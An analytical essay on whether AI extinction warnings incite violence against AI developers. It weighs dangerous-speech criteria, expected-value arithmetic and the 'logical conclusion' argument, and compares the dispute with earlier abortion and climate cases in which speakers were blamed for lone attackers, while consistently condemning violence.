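In a later article on social media platforms, Howard describes the speech he discussed in 2019 more narrowly, as speech that endangers people by "advocating clearly wrongful harms". A forecast of extinction does not advocate harming anyone. Guido Reichstadter's statement that a bullet for AI developers would be a reasonable precaution comes much closer to doing so.

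Susan Benesch has studied a similar kind of speech to help prevent violence. In the early 2000s she noticed that political leaders in many countries had used very similar language in the months and years before mass violence. The Dangerous Speech Project, which she founded, defines dangerous speech as any expression that can increase the risk that its audience will commit or condone violence against members of another group. In its guide, the project advises analysts to consider the message, the audience, the context, the speaker and the medium. An inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are necessary, while the other three factors can make the speech more or less dangerous.

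These factors partly support the accusation against AI doom rhetoric. The guide warns particularly about claims that another group plans to exterminate the audience, because they make violence seem like self-defence. The extinction forecast fits this pattern only partly, because it predicts extermination by a machine that nobody has built yet. Reichstadter's claim that OpenAI's staff want people dead fits much better.

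The audience for AI warnings includes frightened and isolated people, and the guide says that an audience can be a single attacker. Its example is Timothy McVeigh, who was partly influenced by a racist novel when he killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. The context has also become more dangerous since April 2026, because past attacks make people less inhibited about committing new ones. An anonymous account on a chat server has less influence than a famous author, but it may reach a lonely reader every day.

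The Dangerous Speech Project also says that a true message can be just as dangerous as a false one. Benesch's factors therefore help estimate a risk, but they don't show whether the speaker was wrong to take it. The project doesn't want governments to make dangerous speech a crime, and warns that people may become more violent if they have no peaceful way to express a grievance.

### What else matters to blame

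Speakers can be blamed in this way only if they could foresee the harm, but very general foresight can't be enough. Anyone who addresses millions of people can foresee that one of them might do something terrible, just as a car manufacturer can foresee deaths on the road. Foresight counts for more when the speaker has had a specific warning. Stop AI had one when Sam Kirchner allegedly renounced nonviolence, and every campaigner had one after the firebombing. Those who carried on after such a warning could no longer say that the danger had never occurred to them, though this did not automatically make them to blame for what might follow.

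A speaker who wants an attack is to blame even if every listener ignores the message. Nobody has shown that the prominent campaigners want one, so the argument is mostly about whether they have been careless.

James Angove makes falsehood part of the definition of stochastic terrorism, but blame depends more on whether the speaker had good grounds for the claim. Speakers do wrong by lying, even if the lie happens to come true, but not by making a careful forecast that turns out to be mistaken. Well-informed people disagree widely about extinction from AI, so a campaigner can reasonably believe the risk is high. Telling a frightened audience that no informed person disagrees would be less reasonable.

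Speakers also need a better reason to take a large risk than a small one. Gossip about an executive's marriage does not justify any risk to the executive's family. A warning that might prevent a disaster justifies some risk, provided that the speaker could not give it just as well in less inflammatory words. A speaker who warns that "if a company builds this machine, everyone may die" does not need to add that "its managers are murderers", because the accusation tells the audience nothing more about the machine.

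Honoré describes a legal theory that helps explain this difference. Some lawyers think people should answer only for the type of harm their conduct made more likely. A mistaken forecast mainly risks public fear and bad laws, and violence is a more remote danger. Calling someone a murderer risks violence much more directly, because some people will think a murderer deserves to suffer.

### A warning with numbers

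Suppose a toxicologist thinks a popular pesticide has a 70% chance of killing 200 people over the next ten years and a 30% chance of being harmless. If she warns the public, the chance that the government bans it in time to save them all rises by 10 percentage points, and the chance that somebody murders an employee of the manufacturer rises by 0.1 percentage points.

The warning saves 0.7 × 0.10 × 200 = 14 lives on average and costs 0.001 of a life. She should speak, even though she may be wrong and even though an employee might die because she did. If she were only 1% sure about the pesticide, the warning would still save an average of 0.2 lives, or two hundred times what it cost. (This leaves out the cost of banning a harmless product, which could change the answer when the danger is so doubtful.)

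Now suppose she considers adding that the company's managers are murderers, which she knows is untrue. The insult would raise the chance of a killing by another 2 in 1,000. If it persuades nobody, it causes 0.002 deaths on average and has no benefit, so she should leave it out. But if it attracts attention and raises the chance of a ban by another half a percentage point, it saves 0.7 × 0.005 × 200 = 0.7 lives on average, 350 times the number lost.

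If only the totals matter, she should tell the lie. Many people would say she shouldn't, because the managers have a right not to be put in danger by something she knows is false. For AI the total could be eight billion lives, which by the same reasoning would excuse almost any lie about almost anyone. Campaigners who deny that such a total could justify killing an executive should be equally wary of using it to justify slander.

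Nobody knows the real figures for AI warnings or can work them out from existing research. But the example shows why a slight increase in risk isn't enough for an accuser to condemn a warning. It also shows why campaigners can't excuse an insult just by pointing to a large danger.

### Whether violence is the "logical conclusion"

The accusers' main argument is that anyone who really believed AI threatens human extinction would have to approve of violence. Jordan Schachtel makes this argument in The Dossier, claiming that many people in AI safety are utilitarians, who judge actions by their total consequences. For a utilitarian, a larger harm justifies a more extreme response, so an unlimited harm leaves "no logical ceiling on justified action". Schachtel accepts that the campaigners seem sincere when they condemn violence, but thinks their condemnations will be unconvincing until they say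 what people should do if democracy is too slow.

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. Lawful methods won't stop it in time.
3. Attacking AI companies or their staff would make extinction less likely.
4. It is right to injure or kill people whenever this reduces the expected number of deaths.

Someone who accepts all four claims should approve of violence. But a person who believes that AI will cause extinction has accepted only the first, and the campaigners have good reasons to reject the others.

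In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the third premise. He asks how sure you would have to be that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies, and answers that it doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He thinks an attack on one company would be just as useless, because its rivals would carry on.

One reader thought the comparison missed how an attacker is likely to reason. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but Altman helps drive AI development, so a confused person might think that removing him would gain time. Another reader pointed out that "useless" is a stronger claim than "less useful than peaceful methods", and that Yudkowsky's essay relies on the stronger claim.

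The second reader's point matters if the fourth premise is true. With eight billion lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, so a utilitarian can't dismiss an attack merely because its benefit would be tiny. But the same arithmetic applies to the damage. If the attack discredited the campaign and cut a treaty's chance of saving the world by even one in a million, it would cause 8,000 deaths on average. Nobody can measure such small changes in probability, so anyone who claims to know that the benefit is larger is guessing.

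The available research does not support that guess. A third reader cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Nonviolent protest increased support for the protesters' cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest changed it by −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is better evidence that peaceful protest works than that violence backfires, so Yudkowsky's claim that violent movements lose public sympathy needs more support. Another reader objects that such experiments leave out intimidation and that journals may not want to publish papers in favour of violence. If so, the evidence is weaker, but that doesn't show that an attack would help.

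The fourth premise is an ethical theory with no particular connection to AI. A Catholic or a Kantian can expect extinction and still think murder is forbidden. Self-defence can't replace the premise, because ordinary morality permits deadly force only when it is necessary to stop an immediate threat, and an executive asleep at home doesn't pose one. Many utilitarians also advise people to obey firm rules against violence, because people who calculate that a killing would be for the best are so often wrong.

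Yudkowsky holds a similar view. When people asked whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it could stop AI, he denied saying so and linked to his older essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". It argues that people easily persuade themselves that their harmful acts serve the greater good, so they should keep to the rules even when breaking them seems justified. This mostly answers Schachtel, since it implies that even if democracy is too slow, people should keep trying lawful methods and accept that they may fail. Yudkowsky also points out that many people in 1945 feared nuclear weapons would spread until somebody used them, but they didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they were sincere.

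Some campaigners are most open to blame over the second premise. A speaker who says that no government will act has supplied it, and a speaker who calls shooting a reasonable precaution has supplied much of the fourth. A frightened listener might then need only the mistaken belief that an attack would work.

Violence doesn't follow logically from the forecast, but a few listeners may think it does, and speakers can foresee that mistake. Campaigners who know that some people make it have a reason to correct it regularly, by describing what lawful action could achieve and saying that an attack would be both wrong and useless. That isn't a reason to stop making the forecast, just as a doctor shouldn't withhold a diagnosis because some patients react to bad news by buying quack remedies.

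The accusers also speak to these listeners. Anyone who insists that a sincere believer would choose violence is telling frightened believers that the missing premises are true. Yudkowsky notices this but doesn't make much of it, because he thinks his opponents have a right to say what they believe. Even if their argument were valid, it couldn't show that the forecast is false, because whether a machine would kill everyone doesn't depend on what somebody might do to prevent it.

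### Whether the charge rules out serious criticism

Scott Alexander makes a broader objection in "Against Stochastic Terrorism", a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that if it is wrong to say anything that might lead some unknown person to violence, then most serious criticism of anybody is wrong. Seriously criticising people means saying that they are doing serious harm, and some listener may always decide that they should be stopped by force.

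Suppose a reporter discovers that a care home's owner knew about a gas leak that later killed six residents. The story will make people furious with the owner, and deaths of more residents would make them angrier. A rule against reporting that endangers its subject would therefore give the most protection to the people who had done the most harm.

The best answer is that speakers should take care with dangerous criticism but should seldom withhold it. The reporter should check the documents again, ask the owner for a reply, leave out the owner's home address, and then publish. This answer accepts the accusation's reasonable point that speakers owe something even to people they condemn. It also lets us condemn the Nuremberg Files, since opponents of abortion can make their case without crossing out dead doctors' names.

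But this answer permits a carefully argued forecast of extinction, however frightening, so accusers who accept it must give up Shoshana Weissmann's demand that people stop promoting the idea. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, Howard likewise says that a risk of harm isn't enough to justify restricting speech. The speech must also breach a duty the speaker owes to others, and even then a restriction may deter too much innocent speech to be worthwhile.

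Alexander's supporters could reply that "care" is so vague that people could use it to complain about the tone of any criticism they dislike. That is a real danger, and the only protection may be to require accusers to identify the sentence they object to and suggest a safer one that makes the same point. If no safer sentence exists, they are objecting to the point itself.

### Duties that both sides could accept

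People who disagree about extinction could still agree on some modest duties, such as accuracy. A campaigner who gives a forecast should include its conditions and say which parts other experts dispute. People who accuse campaigners of terrorism have the same duty, since that accusation can also put people in danger. Someone who writes that a suspect held "six community roles" in an organisation should find out what the roles were.

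Campaigners can also avoid calling individuals murderers for deaths that haven't happened. They can still say that an executive is reckless, has misled the public or should face prosecution under a particular law. These are serious accusations, but the executive can answer them with evidence, and none implies that he or she wants anyone dead.

Campaigners should also reject violence clearly, before an attack as well as after one. Howard's *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech* bases a duty to argue against calls for violence on the duty to rescue. People should try to talk a listener out of an attack if they can do so with little risk or effort, just as they should save a drowning child. Campaigners are well placed to do this, because a person terrified of AI is more likely to trust them than an AI company. Accelerationists who taunt campaigners for their restraint are encouraging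 violence.

A disavowal can't remove all suspicion. Yudkowsky himself thinks it makes sense for society to penalise movements that seem to benefit from violence, since their leaders could otherwise send out assassins and then disown them. A disavowal is more convincing if it matches what the same people say to friendly audiences. It should also give the moral objection to violence before the practical one.

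People who run forums are partly responsible for what happens there, though nobody can watch every message on a public server. They can publish a rule against advocating violence and enforce it even against popular members. They should also keep a copy of any threatening message they remove, which PauseAI's moderators nearly failed to do with a message from Moreno-Gama. When he asked on Stop AI's forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, a moderator could have asked him privately why he wanted to know, and called the police if he mentioned a target or a plan.

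## The same accusation in the abortion and climate disputes

Americans accused each other of inspiring lone attackers long before anyone firebombed an AI executive's house. Critics blamed a Fox News host for the murder of an abortion doctor, Al Gore for a hostage-taking, and a civil-rights organisation for a shooting at a Christian lobbying group. These disputes are mainly useful for checking whether someone judges such accusations consistently, since few people sympathise with everyone who was blamed. They can't show whether warnings about AI cause violence, and all of them became famous because somebody did attack.

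The check works best if the reader writes down a rule first. For example, someone might blame Eliezer Yudkowsky for the attack on Sam Altman's home because Yudkowsky told a mass audience that a catastrophe was coming and a frightened listener acted. By that rule, Gore is also to blame. A reader who thinks Gore did nothing wrong has to add a condition, perhaps that most experts reject the warning, and then see what the longer rule implies about the abortion cases. Likewise, if defenders of the AI campaigners blamed Fox News in 2009, they need to say what its host did that no AI campaigner has done.

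### George Tiller and Bill O'Reilly

According to Sparrow's *the price of abortions in America* (2009), George Tiller of Wichita, Kansas, was one of the last three doctors in the United States willing to perform late abortions. Scott Roeder, an anti-abortion activist, shot him dead at church on 31 May 2009. Roeder admitted the killing at his trial and said he had wanted to protect unborn children. The jury convicted him of murder, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison.

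Holan (2009), in *Bill O’Reilly called George Tiller “a baby killer” without attribution*, searched transcripts of O'Reilly's Fox News programme and found at least 42 mentions of Tiller by name since 2005. He was called a "baby killer" in 24 of them. Two months before Tiller's death, a jury acquitted him of breaking the state's law on late abortions. O'Reilly called the acquittal "bad news" and said there had to be "a special place in hell for this guy".

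In an earlier broadcast, Fox News' *'The Factor' Comes Face-to-Face With Kansas Abortion Doctor, George Tiller* (2007), a producer approaches Tiller at his car and asks whether the nickname "Tiller, the baby killer" is appropriate, and Tiller calls the police. O'Reilly then says that anyone who prevents Kansas from stopping Tiller "has blood on their hands", including the governor. But he also asks viewers to contact the governor's office, which is lawful. Truthdig's *O’Reilly* quotes a 2006 remark that is harder to excuse: "if I could get my hands on Tiller -- well, you know. Can't be vigilantes." O'Reilly added that it was just a figure of speech.

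The accusation came within hours of the murder. Salon's *O’Reilly’s campaign against murdered doctor* (2009) predicted that O'Reilly would sincerely condemn the killing, but argued that nobody else had done as much to portray Tiller as a savage. Keith Olbermann, a rival host on MSNBC, called Fox News "complicit", according to The Nation's *Olbermann*. Frank Schaeffer, a former leader of the religious right, accepted some responsibility for a climate that had made the murder likely.

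O'Reilly refused to apologise and kept his programme for almost eight more years. In a column quoted in The Washington Times' *O’Reilly’s Response* (2009), he wrote that Tiller "did not deserve his fate" and was entitled to protection, while repeating that Tiller had destroyed thousands of viable fetuses. He also said he had only reported what "some prolifers" called Tiller. Holan rated this false because O'Reilly had usually used the nickname without attributing it. Donohue, in *Scapegoating O’Reilly*, objected that O'Reilly had never asked anyone to post Tiller's address, let alone kill him. This objection would be a good answer to a charge of incitement but a weak one to a charge of stochastic terrorism.

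The evidence that O'Reilly caused the murder is weak. Holan found nobody who said that Roeder watched the programme. Tiller was plainly in danger before it began on Fox News in 1996. Somebody had bombed his clinic in 1986, and another activist had shot him in both arms in 1993. But this history makes O'Reilly's conduct worse, because he used the language of murder about a man whom people had already tried to kill.

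In the AI dispute, the closest match to the rhetoric against Tiller is that of Stop AI's founders, who accused OpenAI of attempted murder and told the public that its staff wanted people dead. The extinction forecast is a poor match because it doesn't single out anyone. The cases also differ in that Tiller's murder achieved some of what Roeder wanted, since Tiller's family closed the clinic for good, whereas OpenAI would have carried on without Altman.

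The abortion dispute is also evidence against the claim that violence is the logical conclusion of believing in AI doom. Someone who thinks abortion is murder believes that a particular doctor is about to kill a particular child. Attacking that doctor would be much closer to an ordinary case of defending another person than violence based on a forecast about a machine nobody has built. Yet millions of Americans think abortion is murder, and almost none of them have attacked a doctor.

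### Colorado Springs and the "baby parts" videos

On 27 November 2015 a gunman killed three people, one of them a police officer, at a Planned Parenthood clinic in Colorado Springs. He wounded eight others, according to the Justice Department's *Robert Dear Indicted by Federal Grand Jury*, though some news reports say nine. Robert Dear reportedly told officers "no more baby parts" after his arrest. He later admitted the shooting in court and called himself "a warrior for the babies", according to WGBH's *Planned Parenthood shooter found incompetent to stand trial* (2016).

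The phrase "baby parts" seemed to refer to hidden-camera videos that the Center for Medical Progress, an anti-abortion group, had released that summer. According to PBS's *Colorado shooter reportedly told police 'no more baby parts'*, activists had spent months posing as medical researchers who wanted to buy fetal tissue. The group alleged that Planned Parenthood was selling such tissue illegally. Planned Parenthood's defenders said the group had edited the videos deceptively.

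Planned Parenthood's president, Cecile Richards, said that hateful rhetoric "has real impact" but did not say that the campaign against her organisation had motivated Dear, according to MPR News' *Did 'hateful rhetoric' cause shooting?* (2015). The Nation's *The Colorado Shooting Comes Amid an ‘Alarming’ Escalation of Anti-Abortion Violence* went further, arguing that likening doctors to murderers, or even to Hitler, does more to incite violence than to promote peace.

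The video makers denounced a "barbaric killing spree" by "a violent madman" in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2015). Carly Fiorina, a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, complained that it was typical of the left to "demonize the messenger", according to The New Republic's *The latest on the Planned Parenthood shooting and its aftermath*. Mike Huckabee, another candidate, called the attack domestic terrorism and said there was no excuse for it, but mentioned in the same sentence that "many millions of babies die" in the clinics.

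Vice News' *No more baby parts* reports that Colorado's governor, John Hickenlooper, asked both sides to "tone down the rhetoric". San Francisco's district attorney made a similarly vague appeal after the attack on Altman's home.

Dear's remark is better evidence of influence than anything linking Roeder to O'Reilly, since it repeats a phrase closely associated with the videos. But two state psychologists diagnosed him with a delusional disorder, and neighbours described a recluse who warned them about government spying. The videos may have made him violent or may only have given his delusions a subject. No jury ever considered the evidence. A state judge found him unfit for trial in 2016, and the federal case, brought in 2019, stalled in a legal fight over medicating him, according to The Journal's *Man charged in Colorado Planned Parenthood shooting dies in federal custody*. Colorado Public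 Radio's *Colorado Springs Planned Parenthood accused shooter dies in custody* (2025) reported that he died of heart failure on 22 November 2025, almost ten years after the shooting.

Daniel Moreno-Gama's case could end in the same uncertainty. His lawyers also say he was psychotic, and a message about AI seems to have shaped what he is accused of doing. The comparison is weaker for blame, because the video makers were accused of faking a scandal, and an AI campaigner who sincerely predicts extinction has not faked anything, even if the prediction is wrong.

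### The Family Research Council and the "Hate Map"

In this case the political sides were reversed. On 15 August 2012 Floyd Corkins, the gay-rights activist whose case James Angove uses to test definitions of stochastic terrorism, entered the Family Research Council's office in Washington with a pistol. The guard, Leonardo Johnson, disarmed him despite being shot in the arm. Corkins was carrying 15 Chick-fil-A sandwiches, which he intended to smear in his victims' faces because the chain had publicly opposed gay marriage. He also had a list of four conservative organisations, and he later told the FBI that he had planned to attack the second one next, according to the Justice Department's *Virginia Man Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*.

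Corkins told investigators that he had taken the names from a list of anti-gay groups on the Southern Poverty Law Center's website, Metro Weekly reported. None of the other cases has such a clear link between a publication and the choice of victim. But Corkins also said he had been thinking about similar violence for years. The list therefore probably explains his choice of target better than his decision to attack.

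The next day, the Council's president, Tony Perkins, said that Corkins "was given a license to shoot an unarmed man" by organisations that recklessly label their opponents as hate groups, as Religion News Service reported in *Family Research Council accuses Southern Poverty Law Center of sparking shooting* (2012). He repeated the accusation that evening on *The O'Reilly Factor*. Kirell's *Tony Perkins To O'Reilly* quotes him making two compatible claims, that the gunman was responsible for the shooting and that the Center was "responsible for creating the environment that led to this".

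Mark Potok, a senior fellow at the Center, replied on its behalf and called the accusation "outrageous" (Potok, 2012, *SPLC*). He said the Center had listed the Council for knowingly spreading falsehoods about gay people, such as the claim that they are child molesters, and not for opposing same-sex marriage. He complained that Perkins was treating fact-based criticism as a suggestion to attack the people criticised.

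Three years later, the Southern Poverty Law Center made the same kind of accusation in *Killings at Planned Parenthood Follow Deceptive Attack Video*, writing that a rash of anti-abortion violence "seemed clearly to have been inspired" by the hidden-camera videos. The Center had some grounds for this, since there had been two small arsons that summer as well as the shooting. But the evidence about Dear himself was a short remark by a delusional man, while Corkins had told investigators that he got his list from the Center. If Dear's remark shows that the videos inspired him, Corkins's statement is at least as good evidence that the Center inspired Corkins.

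The Center could still argue that its listing was accurate and the videos were not, and that truthful criticism is easier to excuse than deceiving the public. This distinction is reasonable, but it helps the Center only if readers accept its account of both publications.

The accusation against the Center has lasted, though later events add nothing to what is known about Corkins. *FBI cuts ties with civil rights group Southern Poverty Law Center*, by Ax and Winter, reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, cut the bureau's ties with the Center in October 2025 and said that the map had "even inspired violence". Federal prosecutors charged the Center the following April, but over its secret payments to informants inside extremist groups, which they call a fraud on donors. The Center denies the charges, according to KSL's *Southern Poverty Law Center charged with fraud over use of paid informants*.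 In August a judge refused to dismiss the case as a vindictive prosecution, Law360's *SPLC Bid To Get Charges Tossed As Vindictive Falls Short* reports.

For AI campaigners, the case is mainly a warning about publishing lists. Corkins used the Center's website to find targets, and an attacker could use a published list of AI executives in the same way. An extinction forecast is much less useful for that purpose. People also know that OpenAI builds AI and that Altman runs it without campaigners telling them, whereas Corkins might never have thought of the smaller organisations on his list without the website.

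### James Lee and Al Gore

On 1 September 2010 James Lee walked into the headquarters of Discovery Communications, a television company in Silver Spring, Maryland, with a gun and explosives strapped to his body. He took two employees and a security guard hostage. After about four hours, police saw him point the gun at a hostage and shot him dead. AP (2010) reported that the hostages were unhurt.

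Lee wanted Discovery to stop "encouraging the birth of any more parasitic human infants" and to broadcast programmes that promoted sterilisation. In 2008 he had paid homeless people to join a protest outside Discovery's offices, and a court had convicted him of disorderly conduct. At that trial he said that Daniel Quinn's novel *Ishmael* and Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* had inspired him to save the planet.

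Some conservative commentators blamed Gore. One of them, Christopher Horner of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that people are responsible for the "reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions". He called such incidents, "willful or not", the "logical consequence of the doomsday rhetoric". Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, quoted the passage in *Right-wing media shamefully try to pin Discovery Channel bomber's actions on Gore*. Garry Tan made nearly the same argument about AI when he called the attack on Altman's home "the predictable endpoint" of an ideology.

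To its credit, the compilation also includes conservatives who refused to blame Gore. The columnist Michelle Malkin called *An Inconvenient Truth* "an incitement to stupidity" but said that it was never meant to incite violence and that Lee was to blame. Glenn Beck said much the same, though he stood to benefit from that view. Less than two months earlier, his admirer Byron Williams had set out to kill people at the Tides Foundation, and blaming only the gunman would clear Beck as well as Gore.

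Quinn had never heard of Lee. He told AP that he would never support Lee's demands for sterilisation and an end to farming, and that Lee was "giving a bad name" to the ideas he claimed to hold. Quinn also thought Lee had misread his argument about food production and population (Lincoln Daily News, 2010).

Lee's views differed from Gore's too. Gore wanted to stabilise the world's population through education, access to contraception and lower infant mortality. Lee called human children "filthy" and wanted to stop all immigration. He liked the science in *An Inconvenient Truth*, but complained that Gore "didn't offer any real solutions" and dismissed the idea that changing a light bulb would make any difference. He seems to have accepted Gore's warning but thought his remedy was far too small.

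Gore's climate warning is the closest precedent for the extinction forecast. He warned a mass audience of a catastrophe, cited scientists and proposed lawful remedies, and a disturbed man who believed him later took hostages. An accuser who blames Yudkowsky but excuses Gore could reasonably reply that by 2010 the great majority of climate scientists agreed that people were warming the planet, while AI researchers are still divided about extinction. The accuser could add that Gore did not predict that everyone would die. The first difference affects how well founded the warning was and the second how frightening it was, but neither shows that Yudkowsky's audience is more likely to become violent.

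Lee's complaint about light bulbs is also relevant to what AI campaigners should say. Someone who hears that everyone is about to die, and is then told to sign a petition, may find the petition absurd. The complaint applies less to Yudkowsky than it did to Gore, because Yudkowsky proposes a worldwide ban enforced by governments, which is at least as drastic as the danger he describes. But in 2023 he did not expect any government to adopt it.

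### The Unabomber billboard

In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, put a police photograph of Ted Kaczynski on a billboard with the text "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" Heartland also planned to use the murderer Charles Manson and the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. Its press release, quoted in the National Wildlife Federation's *Heartland Suggests (and Quickly Retracts) That Believing in Climate Change Puts You* (2012), named James Lee as a candidate for a later billboard. Lee was the only one of the four whose crime had an obvious connection to climate change.

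Heartland wanted to show that belief in global warming was not "mainstream, smart, or sophisticated", and wrote that the most prominent believers were "murderers, tyrants, and madmen", according to Live Science's *New Billboards Compare Climate Scientists and Unabomber, Mass Murderers*. It did not claim that climate scientists had caused anyone's crimes. Its press release conceded that "not all global warming alarmists are murderers or tyrants" (HuffPost, 2012). The climate scientist Ken Caldeira answered that Kaczynski also believed the world was round.

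Heartland switched the billboard off after about a day. Bangor Daily News' *Plug pulled on controversial global warming billboard* (2012) reported that it had infuriated Heartland's friends as well as its opponents. One climate sceptic refused to take part in a Heartland event if the campaign continued, according to Legal Planet's *Murderers, Tyrants, Global Warming and the Heartland Institute* (2012). Heartland's president, Joseph Bast, acknowledged that the advertisement had angered many supporters, but called it an "experiment" and wrote, "We do not apologize for running the ad". The insurers State Farm and USAA then ended their support for Heartland, as the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Unabomber billboard continues to hurt Heartland Institute* records. So Heartland withdrew the billboard because the institute was losing allies over it, and never admitted that the argument was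 bad.

A similar billboard about AI would be more accurate in one respect. Kaczynski's manifesto apparently never mentions global warming, but it does discuss the possibility that people will hand over control to intelligent machines. His discussing it still would not count against anyone else who worries about those machines. People could easily make the same mistake with Moreno-Gama. His recommendation of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is evidence about what influenced him, and people can use it to argue that the book is dangerous, but it is not evidence that the book is wrong.

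### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the billboard because nobody accused it of provoking an attack. It has two rows for AI because the forecast and the accusations of attempted murder differ on nearly every point.

| Speech | Named individuals? | Called them murderers? | Expert support for the factual claim | Did leaders disavow violence? | Violent network already? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
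| O'Reilly on Tiller | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, "baby killer" | Disputed, and a jury acquitted Tiller of breaking the law | Yes, though once alongside a joke about getting hold of him | Yes, with earlier attacks on Tiller himself |
| The Planned Parenthood videos | Mainly an organisation, though staff appeared on film | They alleged illegal sales, and others in the movement spoke of murder | Weak, and critics called the editing deceptive | Yes, after the shooting | Yes |
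| The "Hate Map" | Organisations | No, "hate groups" | Strong on the Council's false claims about gay people, but the label is a judgement | Yes | None comparable |
| Gore on climate change | No | No | Strong | Gore proposed lawful remedies, and Quinn rejected Lee's demands | Some environmental saboteurs, but police believed Lee acted alone |
| The AI extinction forecast | Usually companies | No | Divided | Yes, often and before the attack | No, only scattered individuals |
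| Stop AI's founders on OpenAI | Mostly its executives and staff as a group | Yes, "attempted murder" | None for the claim that staff want people dead | The group did, but Reichstadter excused shooting developers | No, only scattered individuals |

The extinction forecast has much more in common with Gore's film than with O'Reilly's broadcasts. Anyone who thinks O'Reilly behaved badly has good reason to think Stop AI's founders did too, but would need a separate argument to condemn the campaigners who only predict extinction and ask for a treaty.

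Almost everyone in the table disavowed violence, but some did so more convincingly than others. O'Reilly said "Can't be vigilantes" right after imagining getting his hands on Tiller, and the line reads more like part of the joke than a warning to viewers.

The largest difference between the abortion and AI disputes is that abortion's opponents included a violent network. By 2009 anti-abortion activists had been bombing clinics for decades and had murdered several doctors, some of whom had appeared on the "wanted" posters that preceded the Nuremberg Files. A broadcaster who named a doctor knew there were people who might act on it. AI campaigners had no such history to consider before 2026. They have a little now, and if more attacks follow, calling an executive a murderer will become more serious.

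Partisans on either side seldom applied the same rule to friends and opponents. Malkin did when she cleared Gore, whom she despised, of blame, and Schaeffer did when he blamed a movement he had helped to lead. Their judgments deserve more weight than those of commentators who reached the conclusion that suited them. A few people in the AI dispute have also criticised people on their own side, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI and Zvi Mowshowitz.

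## The counter-charge that slowing AI kills people, and the accusers' own warnings

Others in this dispute talk about mass death, as AI campaigners do. Some accelerationists say that slowing AI will kill people it could have saved, and Marc Andreessen has called those deaths a form of murder. Heads of leading AI companies have warned of human extinction for about a decade. Anyone who blames campaigners' rhetoric for the attack on Sam Altman's home should be able to say whether they would judge these statements by the same rule.

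### Deaths that AI might have prevented

Andreessen (2023) writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that AI could fix scores of common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire". He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls it "a form of murder" when people die because someone prevented the AI that would have saved them.

Fortune (2023) replied by asking who seriously wanted to slow down AI in medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. The second question is the better one, because a worldwide cap on training would probably delay some treatments, even though few campaigners want to hold back medical research as such. Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article would have exempted AI trained only on biology, unless the exemption complicated the ban, but scientists also use general-purpose models.

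The manifesto's argument closely resembles one that economists and doctors have made against the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since the 1970s, though it doesn't mention drug regulation. They argue that FDA officials have a reason to be too cautious, because everyone can see the victims of a harmful drug they approve, but nobody can say which patients died waiting for a good one. Critics cite beta-blockers, heart drugs that European patients had years before Americans did. Defenders of the FDA cite thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad while an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it.

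The writer and AIDS activist Larry Kramer used the word "murderer" in that dispute too, in a 1988 open letter to Anthony Fauci, who ran much of the government's AIDS research. That October, the protest group ACT UP held a nonviolent siege of the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. The FDA did speed up, and Kramer and Fauci later became friends. So people can accuse a named official of murder by delay, even while patients are dying every day, without anyone attacking him. It probably helped that ACT UP gave angry people plenty to do and soon won some of what it wanted.

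The FDA can withdraw a drug after it has harmed some patients. The comparison with drugs is therefore weakest for the risk that most concerns the campaigners, an AI that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to withdraw it.

### What a year's delay would have to achieve

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of some 8.2 billion. If AI prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. The delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it reduced the risk of extinction by 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the delay would mean 6 million more deaths, and the threshold would be about 0.07 points. For a five-year delay, both thresholds would be five times as high.

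New treatments need trials and take years to reach poor countries, so nobody expects AI to end death as soon as it is released. That lag hardly changes the calculation, because a year's delay at the start would delay every later stage by a year too.

A 0.7-point reduction is more plausible if the risk is large to begin with. Someone who puts the risk at 10% need only believe that an extra year of safety work would remove about a fourteenth of it. For someone who puts it at 0.5%, no delay could reduce it by 0.7 points. Andreessen writes that techno-optimists believe in neither utopia nor apocalypse, and if he is right about apocalypse, a long delay could cause far more deaths than it prevented. If the campaigners' forecast is right, it justifies a delay of several years, even on very generous assumptions about how much AI would improve medicine.

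The calculation counts only people who are alive now. Including the future generations who would never be born after an extinction would make even a tiny reduction in risk worth a long delay. The calculation also treats all deaths alike. Most people who die in a given year are old, and an ordinary cure might give them another decade, whereas the average living person has about forty years left. That difference also favours delay, unless AI cures ageing itself. Finally, the calculation leaves out the possibility that AI might make life much better as well as longer. That counts against delay, because each year of waiting would postpone the improvement.

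The most important question left out is whether a delay makes AI any safer. If researchers learn little during the extra year, or careful companies stop while careless ones carry on, the world loses the benefits without becoming safer. Andreessen's claim is most plausible about a badly designed pause.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's answer to this question depends on whose lives he counts. In a 2003 paper, he counted everyone who might ever live and found that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who already exist, and mostly recommends speed.

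Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die eventually. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that may kill him, but who will die of the disease without it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

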